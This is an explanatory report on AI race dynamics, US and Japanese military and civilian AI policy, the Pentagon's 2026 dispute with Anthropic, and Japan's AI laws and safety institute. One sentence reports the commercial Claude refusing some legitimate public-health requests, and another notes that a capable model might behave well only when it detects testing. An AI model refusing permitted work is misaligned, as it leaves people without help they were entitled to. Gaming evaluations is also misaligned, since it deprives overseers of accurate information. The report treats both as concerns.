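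The description of the executive mattered far more than position in the race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A government or company that asked one of these models whether to take a dangerous shortcut might therefore get opposite advice depending on the model and the wording of the request. Asking the same model several times might not reveal the problem, because most models varied little from one race to the next. A group of human advisers would be more likely to disagree, which would at least warn a leader that the question is difficult.

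A model can also give a plausible answer without following the game. The researchers checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Much stronger models are available in 2026, so its poor arithmetic is weak evidence about them. Their sensitivity to a described personality is a separate problem, since even a model that calculates perfectly needs information about how much risk its user will accept.

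An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, lists similar weaknesses in language models that play war games. The models' answers depend on the wording of the prompt, and they can reason inconsistently while sounding confident. The article also makes the fair point that we should compare them with human players, who have quirks of their own.

### War games about an AI race

War games resemble government decision-making more closely than experiments do, but they lack most of an experiment's controls. RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of two-hour games about crises caused by AGI, with players including policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Girven, who described the series for RAND, reported that it had reached 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play.

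*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario in which players advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

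These results fit the theory's claim that competitors accept more risk when they think coming first is decisive. But the players already held their beliefs before playing, so the games are better evidence of which opinions go together than of how a foreign threat affects people's judgement. All six games included the Chinese programme, so, like the experiment with pairs, they had no comparison group without a rival. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction. One practical lesson is that players wanted a quick way to check technical claims, both China's timetable and the American company's announcement, before deciding how to respond.

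## How do the United States and Japan differ in tying AI research to the military?

The American military paid for much of the early research on AI and now buys AI from the leading companies. In Japan, the body that represents scientists promised in 1950 never to take part in research for war, and most universities kept their distance from the defence ministry until a few years ago. Such differences depend a good deal on who pays for research and on what terms, though people often attribute them to national character. The terms matter for safety because a military funder can ask for speed, secrecy, or proof that a system works.

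### How the Pentagon paid for American AI

DARPA, the agency that later ran Strategic Computing, opened a computing office in 1962. Its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, preferred to choose good people and leave them alone. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received about $2 million in 1963, and Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University soon had similar support. Researchers mostly picked their own problems, such as proving theorems, playing chess and getting computers to follow English sentences. Research with little military purpose could still be described in military terms in its contract. Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began building in 1966, rolled slowly around a few rooms pushing boxes, but its contract was for applying "intelligent automata to reconnaissance".

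This freedom shrank during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research not directly related to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers kept asking for results they could specify in advance. For a speech programme that began in 1971, they wanted a system that could handle 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Carnegie Mellon's program Harpy met the target in 1976, partly because it accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow grammar. DARPA then declined to pay for the next stage.

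Targets like this drew researchers away from general questions about intelligence and towards problems that could be scored. McCarthy, who thought nobody could know in advance which research would matter, would have seen this as a loss, but it was partly good for safety. From the mid-1980s DARPA had competing laboratories run their speech systems on the same recordings, and a government standards institute scored the results, so a laboratory could no longer choose the examples that made its system look good. But a system could still meet a target without having the ability the target was meant to measure, as Harpy had shown.

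DARPA also held open contests. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 142 miles of desert, and the best entry got stuck after seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year. Many of the engineers later built self-driving cars for private companies, which by the 2010s were spending far more on AI than the military.

The Pentagon changed from the main patron of AI research into one customer among many. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, with Google as a supplier. After thousands of its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, which a university laboratory of the 1960s could hardly have done. A Maven system from the software company Palantir now runs in every regional command and was promised stable funding in a March 2026 memo, according to Bloomberg Government's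 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### The 2026 strategy

The current US policy is a six-page AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Armstrong's model describes this choice, which officials rarely put in writing. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and in the public text he referred to adversaries without naming China.

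Hegseth's instructions reward speed. The military must be able to install a new commercial model within 30 days of its public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. A company that asked the armed forces to wait for further tests would therefore be less attractive to them. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. He ordered officials to measure how fast projects move, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not how often the systems fail. Failures would presumably affect the mission results, but only after somebody had relied on the system during a mission.

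Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that Hegseth also left out any mention of ethical use. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that systems should be reliable and that people should be able to switch them off. A separate directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for realistic testing and human judgment over the use of force. The strategy did not cancel the principles or the directive, but Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Both are departmental policy rather than law, so the new board could in principle waive parts of them.

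The strategy is good evidence that American officials will accept more risk because they believe they are in a race. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because it governs how the military buys and uses AI, not how companies build it. The military is also well behind in carrying out the orders. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who could do four hours' work in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home. The military's own platform did not let the official connect AI to an inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

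### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not accept that language. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new platform, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

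The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of what happened next. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government's systems, and stop it from working with anyone connected to the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

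Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He said the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, mostly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he thought the country might need such weapons one day. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

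On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and formally notified the company in early March. Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its opinions. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, and that Anthropic had no back door into it after delivery. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic already builds restrictions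 into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they held that the law was concerned with the company's actions regardless of its motives.

The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but the Washington ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. By September 10, the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models.

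A developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous tasks shows that it can make the model refuse, and the majority in the appeals ruling counted that ability against the company. Other developers might reasonably conclude that they should build fewer refusals into models they hope to sell to the armed forces, or at least talk about them less.

Competition between AI companies gave Hegseth leverage over Anthropic, though he had justified his strategy by citing a race between nations. At the February meeting he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told reporters in September that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had good reason to play down the loss of Claude. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

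OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that appear similar to those it refused from Anthropic, which makes its dispute with Anthropic harder to explain. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them in public. The contracts may also differ on who decides whether a particular use breaks the limits, which would matter more than the stated limits themselves.

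### A command for autonomous weapons

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. A team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027 to get it running. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want to send the president their choice of commander by January 7, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create the command on his own authority, but the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported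 that support in Congress looked doubtful. West and Strasiser noted in their memo that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The Pentagon has tried to hurry drones into service before. Under its Replicator programme, which began in 2023, it planned to field thousands of autonomous vehicles by August 2025. Some of the systems it chose were unfinished or existed only as concepts. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles, and one unmanned boat lost control when its rudder malfunctioned. These details come from Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The Pentagon gave the work to a new unit, which had less than two years to deliver, while officials warned that China might try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027.

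Fear of a foreign rival probably encouraged the Pentagon to buy drones before they were ready. But weapons programmes without that pressure also run late and buy things that do not work, so fear may not be the only cause. The exercises worked as intended, exposing the faults before anyone had to depend on the drones in a war.

West and Strasiser say they will rely on evidence of this kind. In October they wrote that the military would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Exercises are a sensible way to check the reliability that worried Amodei, but combat is a much worse one because the faults it uncovers harm soldiers and civilians. It also matters who runs the tests. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over its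 own operational testing, so the officers who judged whether a weapon was ready would belong to an organisation meant to field such weapons quickly.

### Why Japanese universities stayed away

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, in force since 1947, renounces war and forbids the country to maintain "war potential". Japanese governments have long interpreted it as allowing the minimum force needed for self-defence, and Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954. The constitution guarantees academic freedom and does not stop professors from working on weapons, but scientists set their own limit on such research.

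Japanese scientists renounced military research through the Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949. In 1950 the Council promised never to engage in scientific research for war, partly out of remorse for what scientists had done in the Second World War. It made a similar promise about military research in 1967, after physicists learned that the US Army had helped pay for a conference in Kyoto.

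In 2015 the procurement agency of Japan's Defence Ministry began paying universities, companies and public institutes for basic research that might lead to new equipment. The Science Council of Japan responded with its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which reaffirmed the two earlier promises and objected that officials, not outside experts, managed ongoing projects. The Council feared that the government would steer the research and keep some results confidential, and it wanted more money for civilian research that scientists could direct and publish freely.

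The Council asked each university to create a system for reviewing the aims, methods and possible uses of proposals that might serve military research, on both technical and ethical grounds. It also asked academic societies to write guidelines for their own fields. It did not tell universities to refuse the ministry's money, and its statements have no legal force. Some universities went further, including Kyoto University, which announced in 2018 that it would not do military research.

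By the ministry's count, universities sent the fund 58 applications in 2015, 23 in 2016, 22 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. Meanwhile, the ministry raised the budget from ¥300 million to ¥11 billion. Most of the fall in applications came before the 2017 statement, so the Council probably strengthened an existing reluctance. A norm without legal force can work well when the people it applies to already agree with it, but it can fade quickly once they stop.

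### How the universities changed course

In July 2022 the Council's president told the government that research could no longer simply be divided into dual-use and civilian kinds. The Council did not withdraw its 2017 statement, but universities now had less reason to fear its disapproval. Politicians had already been putting pressure on the Council. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the scholars it had nominated. In 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a state body into a separate corporation.

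The fund received a record 560 applications in 2026, and the ministry chose 47 projects, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a Vietnamese summary of a Japan Times article. The newspaper Sekai Nippo's column *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026) reports that applications from universities and similar bodies rose from 123 to 291 in a year, and that these bodies won 60% of the projects, or about 28. Its writer welcomed the change and accused the Council of making universities feel they must not take the money.

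Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, saw the numbers as a sign of a clear change in attitude. That only partly explains them. As the columnist acknowledged, universities also apply because they need the money and a record of successful projects. But many professors who would once have been embarrassed to apply evidently no longer are. A physicist or computer scientist who avoids everything with a military use now has few subjects left to study.

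Japan's government wants more permanent arrangements. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy to build dual-use research sites outside universities by fiscal 2030, with protection against leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. 오, writing for the Korean agency Newspim, describes a Defence Ministry plan, first reported by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, that would put centres inside universities and national research institutes by fiscal 2031 and pay for buildings and research posts. The ministry would not, in principle, restrict publication, and scientists could count the results towards their careers.

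These plans address the Council's worry about secrecy in almost opposite ways. A secure site away from campus leaves the rest of the university open but hides the work done at the site. A centre on campus would let other scientists check its work, provided the ministry kept its promise of free publication even when a result turned out to be valuable to an enemy.

Fujitsu has a research contract from the procurement agency to develop "AI staff officers", according to Mynavi News (2026). Several AI programs would work together to gather and analyse information and advise a commander, to speed up decisions. Fujitsu planned to choose start-up partners in June. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded by former Google researchers, also has a defence contract.

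### Japan's rules on human control

As the Defence Ministry began to use more AI, it also began to write rules for it. Its first general policy appeared in July 2024, and guidelines for developing equipment followed in June 2025. The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Officials classify a project as high or low risk, according to whether the AI affects the equipment's power to destroy.
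2. For high-risk projects, they check that the equipment would comply with international and domestic law. If it would select and attack targets without a person, they cancel the project.
3. They check that the design keeps people in control and limits malfunctions.

The ministry cannot do the last step unless contractors disclose their algorithms, and when it issued the guidelines it had not settled how to secure their cooperation. Kyodo's *Japan sets guidelines for expansion of AI-controlled defense systems* reports that reviewers must also confirm that humans are clearly accountable.

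A planned anti-ship missile will be difficult to judge under the guidelines. The Japan News' *Defense Ministry Eyes AI-Equipped Anti-Ship Missiles for Communication to Boost Deterrence* (2025) reports that the missiles would exchange information in flight, change course, and work out the best combination of tactics with decoys and jammers. The ministry asked for ¥200 million to assess the idea and said it would apply the guidelines. Some modern missiles can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which gives an enemy ship time to move or prepare its defences. The project should pass if an officer picks the ship and the AI only works out how to reach it, but if the AI redirects the missiles to a different ship on its own, it has arguably selected a target. Reviewers will have to decide when working out how to reach a target becomes selecting one. Rejecting a project that the armed forces want would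 show that the guidelines are effective.

Japan's Defence Ministry published its Defence AI Vision, a revision of its 2024 policy, on November 27, 2026. The old policy required human involvement, and the new one makes it a fundamental principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", wording that The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* reports and describes as stronger. The new wording is clearer about who must answer for a mistake, but it does not specify how much a person has to do, because a commander could bear ultimate responsibility for a system that made nearly every decision by itself. Another principle partly addresses this by requiring people to keep exercising judgement and not accept AI recommendations blindly. The ministry also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, according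 to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*.

The same document calls for wider use of AI to speed up decisions, which could leave officers less time for the judgement it requires. The ministry also wants to avoid depending on any one supplier, much as Michael did after the Pentagon's experience with Claude. This is harder for Japan because its AI companies are well behind American ones.

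### What military customers do to precautions

Secret work can weaken a developer's precautions even when nobody is in a hurry. Judge Lin's order describes how this happened with Claude. Anthropic trains the commercial version to behave as intended, monitors for harmful use in real time and sometimes stops it, and requires users to accept a list of prohibited uses. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that records a risk score but cannot stop harmful use, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so its two limits depended entirely on the contract.

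There are good reasons for such an arrangement. Intelligence agencies do not want a private company to read their questions, and safeguards meant for the public can hinder legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But if Claude Gov misbehaved unexpectedly, the people best able to recognise the problem might not hear of it. Secrecy also keeps information from the public. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

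Military customers demand precautions that ordinary customers do not. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret projects, and Claude had to meet the government's strictest cloud security standards for unclassified data. A developer might not pay for all of this security unless a customer insisted on it.

Reliability is narrower than safety. An army tests whether a weapon does what its commander wants, including when an enemy is jamming the signals, and a failed test is a strong reason to fix the system. Such a test doesn't show whether a surveillance program that works perfectly is watching people it should leave alone. It may also miss a capable model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested.

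Japan's long abstention from military research is poor evidence of caution about AI. The Council's 2017 statement does not mention AI. Its members worried about war, state control of science and the freedom to publish, and a university could have followed the statement fully and still released a dangerous model to the public. Open publication does help safety indirectly, by letting outsiders look for faults. Japan wrote its detailed rules for military AI only when its armed forces wanted to use the technology, because a ministry that was not developing AI weapons had little reason to decide how to review them.

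## Is Japan giving up caution to catch up?

Japan's civilian ministers admit that the country is behind in AI, and they want to catch up quickly. In some of the formal models, a competitor in that position takes risks it would otherwise avoid. Japan has relaxed its privacy rules to help AI developers, but it is also preparing its first penalties for companies that ignore orders about dangerous AI models. Most of the companies that could face these penalties are foreign, so being behind may have made it easier for Japan to be strict.

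### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025, and the law took full effect on September 1, according to the OECD. Its main purpose is to promote AI. The aims listed in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) include keeping the ability to do AI research in Japan and making the industry more competitive. Article 8 also encourages citizens to take more interest in AI.

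Three articles deal with risk. Article 7 requires companies that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. But if a company refuses to cooperate, the law does not let officials fine it or order it to withdraw a model.

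An expert panel had recommended most of this in December 2024. The official summary, *中間とりまとめ 概要*, started from the view that many people in Japan were anxious about AI and that the country was behind others in developing and using it. The panel wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and ask companies, including foreign ones, for information. However, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), it thought regulation should be limited to problems that companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily, because too much regulation might hold back innovation.

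Catching up was therefore only one of the reasons for the light law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* also connects the law to "agile governance", the Japanese government's view that fixed rules for a fast-changing technology soon go out of date. Japanese ministries have also long managed industries through informal advice, which domestic companies usually follow because they will need the ministry's goodwill later.

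Foreign AI companies have less reason to worry about a Japanese ministry's goodwill. In August 2026 a government panel broadly approved a code asking AI companies to disclose their training data. Despite its title, *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* describes a nonbinding code that lets companies either comply or explain publicly why they will not. A company with few customers or staff in Japan might find it easy to decline.

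### The most "AI-friendly" country

The Cabinet approved Japan's first basic plan for AI on December 23, 2025. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), ministers admitted that people in Japan did not yet use AI much in daily life or at work, and that investment lagged behind that of even some smaller economies. They wanted Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". A draft of the plan set targets to raise the share of people using AI from 26.7% to 50% in the near term and eventually to 80%, according to Azernews' *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use* (2025).

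News reports linked the plan to about ¥1 trillion of investment but disagreed about whose money it was. The Japan News' *Japan Mulls ¥1 Tril. Investment in AI* (2025) reported Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi as saying that the government planned to invest it. TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025) reported that the government hoped to attract nearly the same amount from private investors. The plan does not mention the sum.

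Ministers presented safety as a way to speed up the use of AI. They thought people would be more willing to try AI they trusted, and that Japan could sell reliable AI abroad as it had sold reliable cars. Tanabe (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, found a strong emphasis in the plan on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety, and noted that the United States and the European Union have different priorities.

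In Armstrong's model of a race, every precaution slows a team down, but the plan rests on the assumption that precautions need not do so. That is reasonable for tests that make a product work better, because a factory will not buy a robot that keeps dropping things. It is much less convincing for precautions against misuse, which mostly protect people who are not customers.

The plan also relaxed a precaution. According to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), the government promised in its draft to double the staff who check AI safety and to loosen the rules on personal data. Parliament amended the privacy law in 2026 to let companies share personal data without the person's consent, provided the recipients use it only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. Lawmakers added penalties for companies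 that break the conditions, but people still lose some control over their data.

### The 2026 revision and the goal of third place

The government had expected to revise the plan about once a year, but the Cabinet approved a new version on July 14, after less than seven months. Ministers brought the review forward because of rapid progress in AI, including Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected partners, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

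The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) calls for "AI sovereignty", by which ministers mean being able to choose and run AI without depending too heavily on any one country or company. They want Japan to concentrate on vertical AI, built for a particular industry using that industry's data, and physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. For example, a shipyard's records of how experienced workers solve problems might be valuable training data that no American company has.

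The ruling party had made a similar argument in April in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), writing that the main contest was now over putting AI to use throughout society. A country could gain more from using a slightly older model in every hospital and factory than from owning the newest one, so the party may be right, even though its conclusion is convenient for a country without a frontier company.

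In late November 2026 the government outlined to ruling-party lawmakers its more ambitious goal of third place. The revised national security documents that contain the goal will also call for less reliance on foreign AI, heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI, and technology that other countries cannot do without.

Japan seems to expect that several countries can do well from AI, and that it will have more bargaining power if the leaders need its chips, materials and robots. If it expected the winner to take nearly everything, it would try to win or make terms with the likely winner instead of aiming for third place. Losing third place to South Korea would hardly be a national disaster for Japan, so enmity, in the models' sense, is low in this contest.

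### What Japan is building

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that also does defence research, announced its most ambitious model on October 26, 2026. The model, provisionally named Sawara, will be the first the company trains from scratch. Head Topics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始* reports that Sakana was due to begin training a small version in December and hopes to publish its weights in spring 2027. A larger version would have at least several hundred billion parameters.

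Japan's main projects differ in how far they depend on foreign models:

| Project | How it works | Does it need foreign models? |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's Namazu | Adapts open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese | To build it |
| Sakana's Fugu | Passes difficult tasks to several companies' models and combines the results | Whenever it does so |
| Sakana's Sawara | Trained from scratch, small version first | No |
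| Noetra's model | Planned domestic model from a consortium | Intended to reduce the need |

David Ha, who runs Sakana, said he planned Sawara with factories and industry in mind, according to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026). In the shorter term, he is more concerned with security. Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* reports his view that Japan cannot take access to American and Chinese models for granted in sensitive work. Training from scratch gives Sakana control of the data and methods, and customers will be able to run the small model on their own computers, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026).

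This fear has a recent precedent. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, asked Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company withdrew the models three days after launching them (NDTV, *A Japanese AI System Reportedly Beat Claude 5 On Certain Benchmarks*). Japan's alliance with the United States did not exempt it. Even a short interruption could be serious for a ministry or bank that relied on one of these models for its daily work.

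Sakana launched Fugu the same month, partly to reduce customers' dependence on any one supplier. In Sakana's own tests, the stronger version performed about as well as Fable 5. Early users were less impressed. Fugu took 30 minutes on one researcher's usual programming tests, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026), which also reported doubts about calling such a system sovereign. Fugu can switch to another model if one company withdraws, but it would be much weaker if every American company withdrew at once.

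The consortium Noetra has far more money. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that Japan will invest about $6 billion in Noetra's model and wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040. At the exchange rate of late 2026, $6 billion is a little under ¥1 trillion, so this may be much of the money Takaichi promised the previous December.

The government's GENIAC programme has also helped developers get computing power since February 2024 (鶴岡, 2025, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*). The revised plan adds domestic chips, data centres and a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku. 鶴岡, an official at the economy ministry, justified this support on commercial grounds, saying that relying entirely on foreign AI would increase Japan's "digital deficit". That deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2024, the amount by which Japan's spending on foreign digital services, such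 as cloud computing and online advertising, exceeded its earnings from its own.

Most of this is industrial policy and insurance. Only Noetra's model and the larger Sawara look like possible attempts to reach the frontier, and neither was finished as of December 2026. Sakana argues that a small, talented team can compete because progress depends on how efficiently researchers use computing power as well as on how much they have. That may be true, but American and Chinese companies also have talented researchers, and far more chips.

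A domestic model is worth having as insurance even if it is never the best. A model a year behind the frontier could keep a hospital's records system working during a cutoff, and would make it easier for Japan to refuse a foreign model it considered unsafe. But the domestic model may also create a risk, because Sakana won't be able to enforce Sawara's safeguards after publishing the weights.

### The AI Safety Institute

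Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 to evaluate AI models and write guidance on using them safely. It had 30 staff in December 2025, when the government promised to double that number. Ministers compared it with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million, or ¥20 billion. With 60 staff, the Japanese institute would still be less than a third of that size. Matching Britain's initial budget would take about 2% of the ¥1 trillion that Takaichi announced for AI.

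Under the revised plan, the institute will also test the most capable models for threats to national security, collect reports of incidents and security flaws, and write guidelines for AI agents. Its evaluators will focus on cyberattacks. The government intends to use their findings to press software companies to fix their products faster, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*.

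The institute can do little of this without help from abroad. Foreign companies make the most important models, and the 2025 law does not let officials demand access to them. The government is therefore seeking access through developers and foreign agencies, which it hopes to get before the models are widely used, as CoinGeek notes. A test that starts on release day can still help banks and power companies defend themselves, but it is too late to change the developer's decision to release the model.

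Japan's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much this depends on Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent visited Japan in May 2026 and told ministers that they would get access within two weeks. Anthropic then let the government and some banks use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems (Japan Today, *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said it would be unacceptable for Japanese banks to fall behind those of other countries. In this case, wanting to keep up led Japan to take an extra precaution.

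Officials still want more information from American AI companies. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that Japan will ask them for early notice of the security flaws their models find. If a Japanese hospital learns of a flaw at the same time as attackers, it may not have time to fix the flaw before they exploit it.

### Penalties for the most capable models

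The government began to rewrite its AI law in the autumn of 2026, after learning that some AI providers did not cooperate with its inquiries, which they were free to ignore. On November 11 a working group discussed a draft with safety duties for the most capable AI, backed by orders and penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The telephone company NTT and the Japanese branches of Anthropic and OpenAI gave the group their views, according to SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*.

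A government panel published an outline on November 27, and Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Under the outline, providers of powerful services with many users in Japan would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. They would also have to tell the government when they discovered serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and they might have to verify the identity of people using AI that is very good at hacking.

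If a company failed in one of these duties, the government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a good reason, officials could issue an order, and the company could face a penalty only if it disobeyed that order. A company could also face a penalty for ignoring a demand for reports. This sequence gives companies time to argue or comply, which suits a complicated technical problem but might be too slow during a cyberattack.

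The penalties may also be small. The outline does not set an amount, but one newspaper reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $627,000), which a leading AI company could easily afford. Publicity might hurt such a company more, since Japanese banks and ministries would take a formal order as a warning against its products.

The panel has also not settled how many users a service must have, how quickly companies must report incidents, or whether officials may inspect their offices. The Safety Institute could carry out technical investigations, which would give its work some legal force for the first time. The government hopes to change the law in next year's ordinary session of parliament, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

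### Are the Japanese unusually fond of machines?

The surveys don't fit either of two stereotypes about Japan very well. One is the popular explanation that Japan is enthusiastic because its people like robots, for which writers often cite friendly robots in comics such as *Astro Boy* or Shinto beliefs that objects can have spirits. The opposite stereotype is that the Japanese are too cautious to try anything new.

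For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire about negative feelings towards robots. Americans had the most positive attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent their countries well.

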